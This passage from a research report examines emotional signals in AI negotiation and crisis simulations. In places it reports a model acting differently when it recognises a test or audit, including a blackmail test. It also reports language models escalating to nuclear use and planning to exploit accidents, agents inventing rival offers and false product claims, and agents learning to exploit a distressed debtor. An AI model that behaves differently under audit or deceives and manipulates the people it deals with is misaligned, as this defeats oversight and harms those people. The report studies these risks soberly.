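But anger in one message may be gone by the next decision. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. They found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although it can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. They also trained a detector for emotions that speakers felt but did not show. It identified the hidden emotion in 76% of test dialogues, compared with about 7% for guessing, but the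 passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little emotional content.

The model also uses these vectors for fictional characters, not just for the assistant, so you can't tell from a high anger reading whether an agent is itself angry or is playing an angry customer. The difference need not matter to a seller if an agent playing the part would also walk out.

Practice negotiations could also mislead an auditor. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail test, because the finished model was too aware of being tested to blackmail anyone. An agent that recognised an audit might likewise refuse an offer of 90 during the audit but accept it in a real sale.

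A more basic problem is that the agent's operator may control its anger. A person can't easily turn on rage for just one sentence, but an operator with access to the activations could steer the agent towards anger while it writes the complaint and stop before it considers the price. The auditor would have to check both the model and the whole system while it was making decisions. Measuring the anger also wouldn't reveal the owner's limit. If the operator left the anger on throughout, a soft buyer's agent might refuse 90 as firmly as a resolved buyer's. The seller should then believe its anger for the same reason that he should believe the second kind of deposit.

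### Would people go on responding anyway?

Unlike the calculating seller in the example, real people often respond to signals that in theory they should ignore. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, point out that strangers who have already broken someone's trust often use promises and apologies effectively, even though these cost nothing. The people who conceded more to an angry computer agent than to a happy one in de Melo's 2011 experiment may have been applying a habit that works with other people. Reed and DeScioli describe a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which players who smiled more while talking beforehand were more likely to cooperate, even when the researchers classified the smiles as not genuinely felt. People can respond to a program's smile or scowl out of the same habit, even if the expression has no connection to what the program will do.

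The response seems to fade once people have reason to doubt the display. Andrade and Ho's proposers stopped responding to anger when they noticed it could be fake, and Ho warned that someone who fakes repeatedly may not keep getting good results. De Melo's 2013 experiment and the repeated games run by Antos and colleagues, in which a computer agent's anger won hardly any extra concessions, fit this pattern. These studies don't show how quickly people learn. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people through many negotiations with an openly artificial agent and see whether its anger wins less each time.

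Outside the laboratory, learning may be slow because successful bluffs stay hidden. A large retailer could learn faster by refusing to lower its price for a random 5% of angry buyers and counting how many still pay. In the example, it should stop giving in to anger if more than a third of them pay 90. Someone selling a single bicycle can't run that test. A language model that keeps no memory between negotiations can't either, unless its operator records the results and changes its instructions.

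## Will an opponent read the signal as it was meant?

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent is honest. Its owner will pay at most $450, the seller is asking $500, and the agent shows anger only because it will leave if he insists on that price. Even a seller who trusts the agent could misunderstand it. He might not notice the anger, or he might take it as an insult. This is a problem of legibility, which is whether the receiver understands a signal as the sender intended.

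### Choosing a face or a phrase

An agent with an animated face would probably scowl to signal anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that anger, fear, happiness and three other emotions each have a characteristic facial expression. It found weak evidence that people reliably scowl when angry, and hardly any that scowling is specific to anger. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. They also scowl when confused or concentrating.

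If angry people seldom scowl, that is mainly a problem for programs that read faces. An agent sending a signal can still use a stereotypical scowl, provided that viewers take it for anger. They usually do when they have to pick from a short list of emotions, but the list rules out other answers. When experimenters paired scowling faces with stories about other states of mind, participants labelled the faces "determined" or "puzzled". A seller has no such list. If he thinks the agent is determined, the scowl still serves its purpose, but if he thinks it is puzzled, he may just explain his price again.

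Copying a skilled actor's expressions may not help an AI system make its signals clear. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency and distinctiveness. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. Context should therefore help a bargaining agent somewhat, since a seller who sees its reaction to his price knows what it is reacting to.

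Written anger can be hard to recognise too. In *Are You Angry (Happy, Sad) or Aren't You?*, Laubert and Parlamis (2019) compared how 14 people labelled the emotions in email negotiations across four studies. Agreement was low in all four, except in one scenario where it was moderate, and people often gave the same passage contrary labels. In the first study, two people labelled 1,317 short passages from a negotiation in which no deal could satisfy both sides. The last study compared the labels of seven of the negotiators with an outsider's. Text-analysis software agreed with people no better than people agreed with each other.

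These negotiators were not trying to make their emotions easy to label, so an agent that chooses its words for clarity should be easier to read. Human annotators agreed 72% to 86% of the time on which emotions Luca and colleagues' models displayed. But readers who agree that a message is angry may still disagree about what the anger implies about price.

### Strength and channel

A stronger display of emotion is easier to recognise. *Emotion Ratings* describes a study in which people sorted sentences into neutral and emotional. They were more confident when the emotion seemed stronger, and their confidence roughly tracked how much they agreed with each other. An agent could therefore make its anger clearer by exaggerating it, or by using a voice or a face as well as text.

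In the first experiment in *Anger Expression in Negotiation* (Yun and Jung, 2022), 470 people in South Korea each played the seller of a used phone. They had to ask for 800,000 won (about $720) in the first two rounds and could choose their price in the third. Before the third round, the buyer rejected their offer, either neutrally in text or angrily, through text, an angry emoticon, a voice recording or a video. In the voice and video versions, acting students sighed and raised their voices as they said they were angry about the offer.

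| Buyer's message | Anger that sellers perceived (1 to 9) | Average concession | Standard deviation of concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 3.60 | 9.57 | 5.14 |
| Angry text | 5.97 | 9.97 | 4.81 |
| Angry emoticon | 5.86 | 10.80 | 5.77 |
| Angry voice | 7.79 | 17.84 | 11.04 |
| Angry video | 7.56 | 15.11 | 11.40 |

The concessions are probably in units of 10,000 won, in which case sellers cut the price by about 12% after the neutral message and 22% after the angry voice. Sellers noticed the anger in the text and the emoticon but did not concede significantly more because of it.

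The advantage of voice is less certain than it looks, because the experiment had no calm voice message. Some sellers may have conceded more simply because they heard a person speak. Concessions also varied about twice as much after the voice and video messages as after the text ones. An angry voice won larger concessions on average, but any one seller's response was harder to predict.

In the second experiment, 189 people watched either a mild or an intense version of an angry video. They rated the anger 5.95 out of 9 in the mild version and 7.21 in the intense one, but their average concessions (20.91 and 19.62) did not differ significantly. Those who saw the intense version were less willing to deal with the same person again.

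A robot body can also make emotional signals harder to read. Sato, Uchida and colleagues (2024) compared on-screen characters with humanlike robots in *People Negotiate Better with Emotional Human-Like Virtual Agents Than Android Robots*. According to *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, intense joy on an android can seem uncanny, which makes it harder for people to understand the emotion and infer what the robot wants. This matters when a deal has several parts, because the other side can use the robot's joy at one part of an offer to infer which part it values. Hardware may be partly responsible, since *Comparing an android head with its digital twin* (2023) notes that it limits what android faces can express.

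An agent's body can also send signals that nobody intended. Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024), in *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, compared an apparently male agent with one that had no body. Men were more satisfied with their results against the male agent, and women were less satisfied. The researchers had not ruled out other explanations, but the finding is a reason to test an agent's body separately from its emotional signals.

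### The receiver's habits and culture

How angry a face looks depends partly on which faces the viewer has seen before. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, children and adults sorted faces, ranging from neutral to scowling, into "calm" and "upset". Seeing more scowls raised the intensity at which they called a face upset, and seeing more neutral faces lowered it. If buying agents scowled at every opening price, sellers might come to regard a mild scowl as normal. Personal history matters too, since children who have been physically abused recognise anger from less information and see it more readily in ambiguous faces.

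People in different cultures can read the same face differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat to attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers usually call fearful. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, asked to describe faces in their own words, called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they also often used "angry" for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* attributes such readings to cultural learning. Some people in these studies described an action instead of a feeling, saying for instance that a person with wide eyes was "looking".

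Most commercial agents will meet people who know Western stereotypes of emotional expression from films and emojis, so the larger difficulty may be whether those people find anger acceptable. Norms about the acceptability of anger seemed to explain why the Asian and Asian American negotiators in *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations* conceded less to an angry opponent.

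A designer could not safely turn this into a rule for each region, because Yun and Jung's South Korean sellers conceded more, not less, after hearing an angry voice. The two studies used different tasks and channels, and people may have different norms for selling a used phone online than for other negotiations.

### What is the anger about?

A receiver who recognises the anger and finds it acceptable still has to work out its cause. It matters whether he thinks the anger is about his offer or about him, as it did in the experiment by Steinel and colleagues.

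Even anger at an offer can be ambiguous when the offer covers several issues. If a seller proposes $460, collection on Sunday and no returns, he cannot tell from an angry reply which of these to change. He might offer a different day when the agent wanted a lower price. The kind of conflict also matters, since Harinck and Van Kleef found in 2012 that anger helped only in conflicts over interests, such as who gets how much.

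The seller may also leave. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) proposed that negotiators who can walk away are more likely to do so when the other side is angry. An agent that meant to say "I can't pay that much" could therefore lose a seller who would have accepted $440.

### How often must the seller get it right?

Whether anger is worth the risk depends on how often people misread it and what that costs. Suppose the agent gains $20 when the seller reads its anger as a firm limit, and loses $30 when he reads it as hostility. These amounts are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. If the seller reads the anger correctly with probability *p*, its expected value is

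20*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 30

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.6.

| Chance of a correct reading | Expected value of showing anger |
|---|---|
| 50% | −$5 |
| 60% | $0 |
| 72% | $6 |
| 86% | $13 |

Expressing anger raises the agent's expected profit when *p*, the share of sellers who understand the signal, exceeds the loss from being misunderstood divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from being understood. If the gain is $20 and the loss is $10, the agent breaks even when a third of sellers understand. If the loss is $80, because the seller would leave and the buyer has no good alternative, the agent breaks even only when 80% understand.

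The 72% and 86% in the table match the range of agreement about the emotions in Luca and colleagues' messages, but the chance of a correct reading is lower if some sellers recognise the emotion and misread its purpose. Suppose 86% of sellers recognise the anger, and 70% of those take it as a firm limit and the rest see hostility. Only 60% of all sellers (0.86 × 0.70) then read it as the agent intended. If those who missed the anger reacted as badly as those who saw hostility, the expected value would be about 10 cents. If they carried on as before, at no cost to the agent, it would be $4.30.

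### The receiver is part of the code

A code works only if both sides use the same one, so the sender can't settle a message's meaning alone. For example, the bicycle buyer's first reply was "Five hundred? You are wasting my time." A person may hear an insult. A large language model may treat it as a familiar style of haggling and answer with a discount or an apology. A small model may mix up who is complaining about what. A simple bidding program that searches messages for numbers might record an offer of $500 and accept it.

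These receivers are hypothetical, but such differences have already appeared in tests. The wording EmoDistill learned, for instance, did well against two large models and badly against a small one.

The robot in *Personalized Affective Perception* shows how a receiver's own rules can change what a display does. The robot multiplied its reading of the student's face by a weight of

(1 − *t*²) × *A*²

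where *t* is the share of the negotiation time that has passed, and *A* is a score between 0.25 and 0.75 for how often the student's moves had responded to the robot's. Halfway through a negotiation with a highly responsive student, the weight was 0.75 × 0.5625, or about 0.42. When 90% of the time had passed and the student was unresponsive, it was 0.19 × 0.0625, or about 0.01. The same change of expression could therefore affect the robot's target about 35 times as much in the first case as in the second. A student who saved a look of dismay for the last minute would have achieved almost nothing.

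Artificial receivers have one advantage for a designer, who can test a message on them in advance. A company could send the same complaint to a thousand copies of a model, prompt each to estimate the buyer's limit, and reject any wording that produces widely varying estimates. This would measure legibility directly instead of inferring it from the final price. The results might not carry over to a real opponent using another model, or the same model with different instructions.

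### Would a plain statement do better?

An agent that wants the seller to know it will leave could tell him so. *Hot or cold* (Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2011) compared anger with explicit threats in three computer-mediated negotiations. The first experiment found that angry messages won more concessions than a control because people saw an implied threat in them. If anger works by implying a threat, stating the threat should work at least as well.

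In the second experiment, participants played sellers against a programmed buyer that they believed was a person. According to Krakovsky (2012), writing for Stanford's business school, the angry buyer complained that the offer "begins to seriously get on my nerves", while the threatening buyer wrote, "Take it or leave it." Over six rounds, threats won about 15.5 of a possible 16 concessions when they came before the last two rounds, and anger at the same stage won just over 14. Both worked less well earlier, but threats still won more. In a follow-up study, people found the threatening buyer more likeable than the angry one.

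Sinaceur and colleagues attribute the difference to poise, or seeming confident and in control. People may think that an angry negotiator is speaking on impulse and won't follow through, while a calm one has thought about it. It is unclear whether a program would gain as much from seeming calm, since few people expect software to lose its temper.

The messages differed in how explicit they were as well as in tone. "Take it or leave it" states what will happen if the seller refuses, but he has to infer this from a complaint about nerves. Threats may have done better because they were explicit, not because they were calm. Researchers could test this by having the buyer make the same threat both calmly and angrily.

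In the third experiment, threats still won more than anger when the receiver had an attractive alternative. This does not show that threats work better than saying nothing, because anger may have won little from such receivers or even backfired.

Anger is also harder to justify when a plain, calm statement is an option. If that statement were worth $10 in the earlier example, the opponent would have to read anger correctly more than 80% of the time for anger to be the better choice, compared with 60% for it to beat silence. At 72%, anger would be better than silence but worse than the calm statement.

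An honest agent can be clear without revealing its owner's whole position. If it states that its limit is $450, the seller will probably ask for $450. It could instead write, "I won't pay $500, and I'll buy another bicycle if you can't come down." This is true, and it tells the seller that the price is the problem and what will happen if he doesn't lower it, without revealing the limit.

Two artificial agents could agree on signals before they start bargaining. Each offer might carry a field marked "firm" or "flexible", with "firm" meaning that the sender will leave if the other side refuses. The receiver would not have to guess whether a complaint was about price, delivery or manners. Such a code would make the signal clear but not guarantee that it was true, because an agent can falsely mark an offer "firm" just as it can fake anger.

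Better understanding between negotiators does not always lead to better outcomes. Johnson and Gratch (2020), in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations*, found that people were worse at seeing an agent's point of view when it communicated implicitly, yet they reached better outcomes. An agent that paid attention to people's implicit communication understood them better but did not get better results. Designers therefore need to measure both understanding and outcomes.

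Plain statements and agreed codes may also influence people less than expressions of emotion do. Disappointment can make the other side feel guilty, and an apology can improve their opinion of the sender. A data field such as "disappointed: 0.7" seems unlikely to do either. An agent dealing with a person could still express emotion in a clear statement, for example by writing that it is disappointed because $500 is more than its owner can pay.

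The vagueness that makes emotional hints easy to misread also makes them easier to take back. Suppose the other bicycle sells during the talks, and the buyer is now willing to pay $480. If her agent has only sounded annoyed, it can soften its tone and continue. If it has said it will never pay more than $450, it has to explain why it is now offering more, and the seller may doubt the next limit it states.

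## Can AI systems send or read emotional signals in crises between states?

In September 2021 Australia dropped a $65 billion contract for French submarines in favour of an American deal. The French foreign minister called it a betrayal, and France temporarily recalled its ambassador to the United States. That dispute was unlikely to turn violent, but governments also display anger, sympathy and regret in crises that could end in war. AI systems could analyse these displays for a government, draft statements that express such emotions, or control ships and aircraft whose movements a rival has to interpret.

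### How anger changes a conflict

France was angry partly because it had expected better from its allies. Political scientists have included this role of expectations in a mathematical model that extends work on cycles of conflict by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky. In the model, two groups, such as rival states, deal with each other through a succession of leaders. Each leader sees the other side's last move, answers it, and then makes a move towards the other side's next leader.

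Every move is either conciliatory or aggressive. Hostile leaders always choose aggression, while friendly ones prefer to match what the other side does. Neither side knows which kind of leader it faces. Accidents sometimes make a conciliatory move look aggressive.

A leader becomes angry only after a move that looks aggressive, and the amount depends on how surprising and how deliberate it seems:

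anger = (probability she had given to a conciliatory move) × (probability that the aggression was deliberate)

Her anger makes the other side's gains unpleasant to her:

value of an outcome = own payoff − α × anger × other side's payoff

α is the leader's sensitivity to anger. Suppose a friendly leader had expected conciliation with probability 0.8 and thinks the aggression was deliberate with probability 0.75. Her anger is then 0.6. If she makes a peaceful move and the other side responds peacefully, each gets 1. If the other side attacks, she loses 0.5 and it gains 1.5. If she attacks, the other side fights back and both get 0.

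She puts the chance of a peaceful response at 0.6. If we ignore further accidents, a peaceful move is then worth 0.4 to her (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5) and 1.2 to the other side (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5).

| Sensitivity to anger (α) | Value to her of a peaceful move | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.40 − 0.30 × 1.2 = 0.04 | Peace |
| 1 | 0.40 − 0.60 × 1.2 = −0.32 | Attack |

The most sensitive leader attacks although peace would pay her better, because she would rather gain nothing than see the other side benefit.

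Anger can't keep a conflict going forever in this model. If aggression were certain, leaders would expect it and no longer be angry about it. They would also learn nothing new about the other side from it, so friendly leaders who had started out reasonably trusting would try conciliation again.

If everyone knows that a state angers easily, its aggression is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because it may only be temporarily angry. Friendly leaders of a rival state then retaliate less often. But a friendly state that really does anger easily faces more aggression overall. It would do best if others believed that it angered easily but it did not, which is roughly what a machine's display of anger offers.

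### Angry threats by real leaders

The model includes moves but no words, so it can't show whether a rival believes an angry speech. For *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (2024), Yoon collected 5,807 paragraphs from leaders' speeches and other spoken statements about their adversaries, covering 184 crises between pairs of states from 1946 to 1996. Yoon and two student assistants marked each paragraph for threats and, separately, for anger. They counted a paragraph as angry if the leader named the emotion, implied it, insulted the adversary or accused it of deliberate wrongdoing.

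Leaders who started a crisis were slightly more likely to win it when they combined threats with anger. When such a leader's anger score was one standard deviation above the average, threats added about one percentage point more to the chance of winning. When these leaders showed little anger, their threats had no reliable effect. Anger did not reliably change the effect of defending leaders' threats, perhaps because their adversaries already expected them to be angry.

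A leader who has already decided to fight may both sound angrier and hold out longer, so the link need not mean that anger made threats more believable. Yoon checked for this and found that stronger states did not show more anger, and that winners did not get angrier as victory approached. But military strength is different from determination, which nobody can observe directly. The result was also not statistically significant when Yoon stopped counting accusations as anger. Leaders expressed public anger in only about 80 of the crises, so the estimate rests on few cases.

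Yoon's experiments give better evidence about cause. In May 2023, 1,012 Americans read about a naval standoff set in 2040, after an American and a Russian ship carrying sensitive military technology collide. They estimated the chance that Russia would use force, read a threat from Russia's leader, and estimated it again. The leader either yelled in outrage and said America's behaviour had angered his country, or made the threat in a calm, measured voice.

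| Russian leader's threat | Estimated chance of force before | Estimated chance of force after |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 53.1% | 65.2% |
| Calm | 53.8% | 50.6% |

After the threat, the two groups' estimates differed by 14.6 percentage points. In the angry version, 59.1% thought the leader would accept 3,000 military casualties, compared with 48.5% in the calm one.

Yoon's experiment compared the same threat delivered angrily and calmly, which Sinaceur and colleagues had not done. In their price negotiations, a calm threat won more than an angry complaint, but in Yoon's crisis the angry threat was more believable than the calm one. Because every version described the leader's tone, part of the difference may come from calmness making him look less serious. People can also believe a threat without giving in to it. The angry leader raised people's hostility more than their fear, and Yoon did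 not measure whether they wanted to back down. People with hawkish views on foreign policy responded less to the anger, which matters if the officials who advise leaders are more hawkish than the public.

A second experiment, with 2,959 Americans, tested whether an angry threat puts more of a country's reputation at stake than a calm one. In the scenario, a US president threatened an invading country, either angrily or calmly, and then either sent troops or did not. Participants thought other countries would be less likely to believe American threats if he failed to act. Compared with sending troops, failing to act lowered this rating by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 after an angry threat, and by 0.38 after a calm one. An angry leader may therefore have slightly more to lose by bluffing, which gives an adversary a reason to believe him.

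### Displays of restraint

The political scientist Todd Hall calls it emotional diplomacy when a state's officials coordinate to display an emotion, whatever they feel in private. He studied anger, sympathy and guilt. West Germany's official expressions of guilt towards Israel came with large reparations, so Israel did not have to judge them by words alone.

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for reducing tension between the superpowers that also relied on deeds. One side announces a small concession in advance, makes it on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the other side to make one of its own. If the other side does, the next concession can be larger. Each concession has to be small enough that the side making it could still defend itself if the other took advantage.

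President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. That August, the two superpowers and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. This example can't show that the method works in general, because the Cuban missile crisis had given both superpowers other reasons to reduce the danger.

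A program could easily follow Osgood's schedule, but it would have more trouble judging whether a rival's small concession was sincere, a trick to gain time or an accident, which people also find hard.

### Reading leaders and writing their messages

Leaders have sometimes been confident and wrong about each other's intentions. After meeting Hitler, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain was convinced that Hitler would keep his promises. Software might judge intentions better, but Yoon's data show only that even simple software can measure angry language in translated speeches well enough to find a pattern across many crises. The student assistants agreed with Yoon about which paragraphs were angry 90% and 83% of the time, and the main result held when Yoon replaced all their judgements with an automatic count of angry words.

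Predicting one leader's next move is much harder, and Yoon did not attempt it. Since anger made so little difference to who won, an accurate anger score would probably add little to a forecast. A government that knew its rival was using such software could also write its speeches to mislead the software.

The evidence about drafting is indirect. Nobody in Yoon's experiments read a statement by a language model or learned that a machine had drafted one. The angry leaders also yelled, which isn't possible in a written draft. Yoon argues that anger is believable partly because people struggle to fake a raised voice or a flushed face, but this reason doesn't apply to a prepared text.

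A leader who delivers a threat drafted by an AI system still stakes his reputation on it. If the second experiment's finding about reputation holds, an angry line could keep some of its force even when the adversary suspects that software wrote it. But the draft could also commit the leader to more than he intended.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in crises over alliances, scarce resources, fear of a first strike and regime survival.

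In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model was told about the accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack.

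| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of games without one.

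Threats seldom calmed the other side. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But he did not measure or vary emotion, and the rules of the game could explain some of the aggression. Each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would therefore lose territory unless its rival conceded at least as much, so a person who cared only about winning might not have conceded either.

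The models wrote about emotions and reputations. In one game with a deadline, Claude noted that "desperation may override" whatever had kept GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. Claude still underestimated the escalation, predicting only a demonstration when GPT-5.2 went on to threaten a strategic strike.

Gemini treated its unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of turns. This resembles Richard Nixon's "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. The strategy did not obviously help Gemini, which won the fewest games. Opponents rated it as not credible 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly repeating its role.

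In the passages that Payne quotes, the models sometimes planned to exploit the misunderstanding caused by an accident, even though they had an obvious reason to explain themselves or express regret. After one accidental escalation, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. A rival that learned to expect models to exploit accidents would have less reason to believe a sincere apology for one.

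Other simulations have produced mixed results on how aggressive the models are. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several earlier models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Payne reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. But in another Taiwan exercise, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human team kept raising the stakes and signalling that it would confront China, while the AI team tried to limit the confrontation.

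The games used different models, instructions and rules, so their results don't show how AI behaves in general. Payne's three models had successors by late 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control, where a willingness to concede matters more. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) objects that games between AI systems reveal little about a nuclear crisis that people control. Another War on the Rocks article calls for repeatable, controlled wargames with calibrated AI players.

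To learn about emotional signals, researchers would also need to hold each side's actions constant and vary only the tone of its statements. Payne's models chose both their actions and their words, so even a careful count of angry words could not separate the effect of the words from the effect of the actions.

### Machines whose movements a rival must interpret

An adversary may take an uncrewed ship's sudden turn as a threat or its slow retreat as a sign of restraint, even though the ship has no face or voice. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, examines such signals and draws on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The players signalled resolve by setting their machines to different levels of autonomy. Giving a machine more autonomy can make a threat more credible because its owner has less chance to stop it, much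 like Thomas Schelling's example of an army that burns the bridge behind it so that it can't retreat.

Crewed ships and aircraft seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that a government that puts its own people in danger has more to lose, and so more reason to respond to an attack. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

RAND concluded from a wargame that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This was an implication RAND drew, not something that happened in the game. It is plausible because restraint often means not doing something, such as not firing at an easy target, and a program that looks for hostile acts could miss that. But one wargame can't show how often this would happen or whether a better program would avoid it.

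Some evidence also suggests that AI changes crises less than people fear. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes crisis games held with experienced players in early 2023. The organisers randomly varied the AI's capability, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. The games tested how people act when AI is in the background, so they don't show how a machine would read a signal.

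Clear rules could make a machine's movements easier to interpret. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reports on a wargame by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution about encounters with uncrewed Chinese vehicles. Existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air are often ambiguous for such vehicles or don't apply to them. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused or broke its word. A rival can check whether a drone always keeps its distance, just as it can check Osgood's small concessions.

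### Why price haggling is a poor guide

Crises between states are much rarer than haggling between buyers and sellers. In Yoon's collection, which covers the whole world over half a century, the side that started the crisis won about 31 of them, or 17%. Nobody could assemble enough real crises to train a system such as EmoDistill, and an agent trained on simulated ones would learn the simulation designers' assumptions about how leaders react.

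A leader's anger also reaches more people than the rival it is aimed at. In Yoon's second experiment, foreign-policy doves preferred a president who carried out his threat to one who stayed out of the conflict, by about 23 percentage points when he had been calm but only 7 when he had been angry. Among hawks, anger seemed to increase the advantage, although that difference could have been chance. Allies and the rival's own public would also be listening. Unlike a bicycle seller lowering his price, the rival's leader would be conceding in front of an audience, which might be harder after a public insult.

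Neighbouring states also can't switch neighbours, so their conflicts resemble disputes more than sales. In those crises, one leader's anger strongly predicted the other's.

No government could test at random whether nuclear threats are bluffs, as a large retailer can with angry customers. No great-power crisis since 1945 has ended in nuclear use, so there is no record of which displays of anger or restraint would have failed to prevent it.

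## What harm can emotionally skilled bargaining agents do, and what rules apply?

An emotionally skilled agent can pressure a person into a bad deal. It can also pressure the person's own agent, in which case the person bears the loss without ever seeing the messages. These two harms need to be considered separately because lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules with messages to people in mind.

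### A debtor in distress

Long and colleagues built most of their emotional agents to collect debts, and tested them on language models playing businesses that owed money. Suppose instead that the debtor is a woman who owes €2,400 on a credit card, and a collection company's AI agent asks her by chat when she will pay. She replies, "I lost my job in March and I can't sleep for worrying about this. I could maybe manage €50 a month." After rent, food and heating, she has about €120 a month left.

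The agent could infer that she is frightened, that her income has fallen and that she wants the conversation to end. It might also guess that €50 is not her limit, because she offered it before anyone pressed her. It can't see the €120, and she may be too upset to work out what she can afford.

The agent could answer with compassion, ask what she has left each month and suggest €100, which would clear the debt in 24 months, ignoring interest. It could also answer with the same compassion and ask for €150. That would clear the debt in 16 months if she could keep paying, but it would leave her €30 short every month, so she would have to borrow or fall behind. The agent could also express disappointment to make her feel guilty, or warn her in an alarmed tone that the offer ends tonight.

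Whether the agent is manipulating her depends more on whether it uses her fear to get an agreement she would refuse if she were calm and understood her options than on the emotion it displays. It can use the same kind words to offer a plan she can afford or one she can't.

An agent trained like those in the debt experiments would get no extra reward for choosing the affordable plan. EmoDebt's score, for instance, did not measure what happened to the debtor after the deal. Such an agent could learn to exploit panic without anyone at the company asking it to.

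Human collectors can exploit panic too. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI persuaders have further advantages because they don't tire, can draft many replies and send the most persuasive, and can contact someone as often as works best. It also argues that they lack a person's concern for reputation, though the company that runs them may still have a reputation to protect.

### How persuasive is AI now?

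*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something else, AI moved their ratings by about 14 points more, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3 points more.

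In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

Emotional skill may explain little of this advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. People who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on everything else, perhaps because it had convinced them.

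The woman with the credit card debt may therefore be at less risk from faked compassion than from dozens of confident statements about court fees and credit scores. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline would not help a debtor who agrees to a repayment plan during the conversation. But she has more reason to resist than someone giving away part of a small bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test bargaining or debt collection.

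It is also unclear how much an agent would gain by tailoring its messages to her distress. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

### When the user's agent gives way

Long and colleagues warn in *EmoDistill* that training models to be polite and accommodating makes them vulnerable to emotional pressure when they bargain on someone's behalf. Earlier experiments offer some support, since neutral buyers accepted more often when the seller acted surprised, and EvoEmo's buyers saved money at the expense of whoever the sellers represented. But the emotional agents' offers and arguments may partly explain both results.

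Some of the pressure consists of falsehoods. Long and colleagues found that sellers in the EvoEmo negotiations made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that some models invented outside offers, OpenAI's o4-mini most often. An agent that resists emotional appeals could still believe an invented rival bid, so it also needs a way to check facts.

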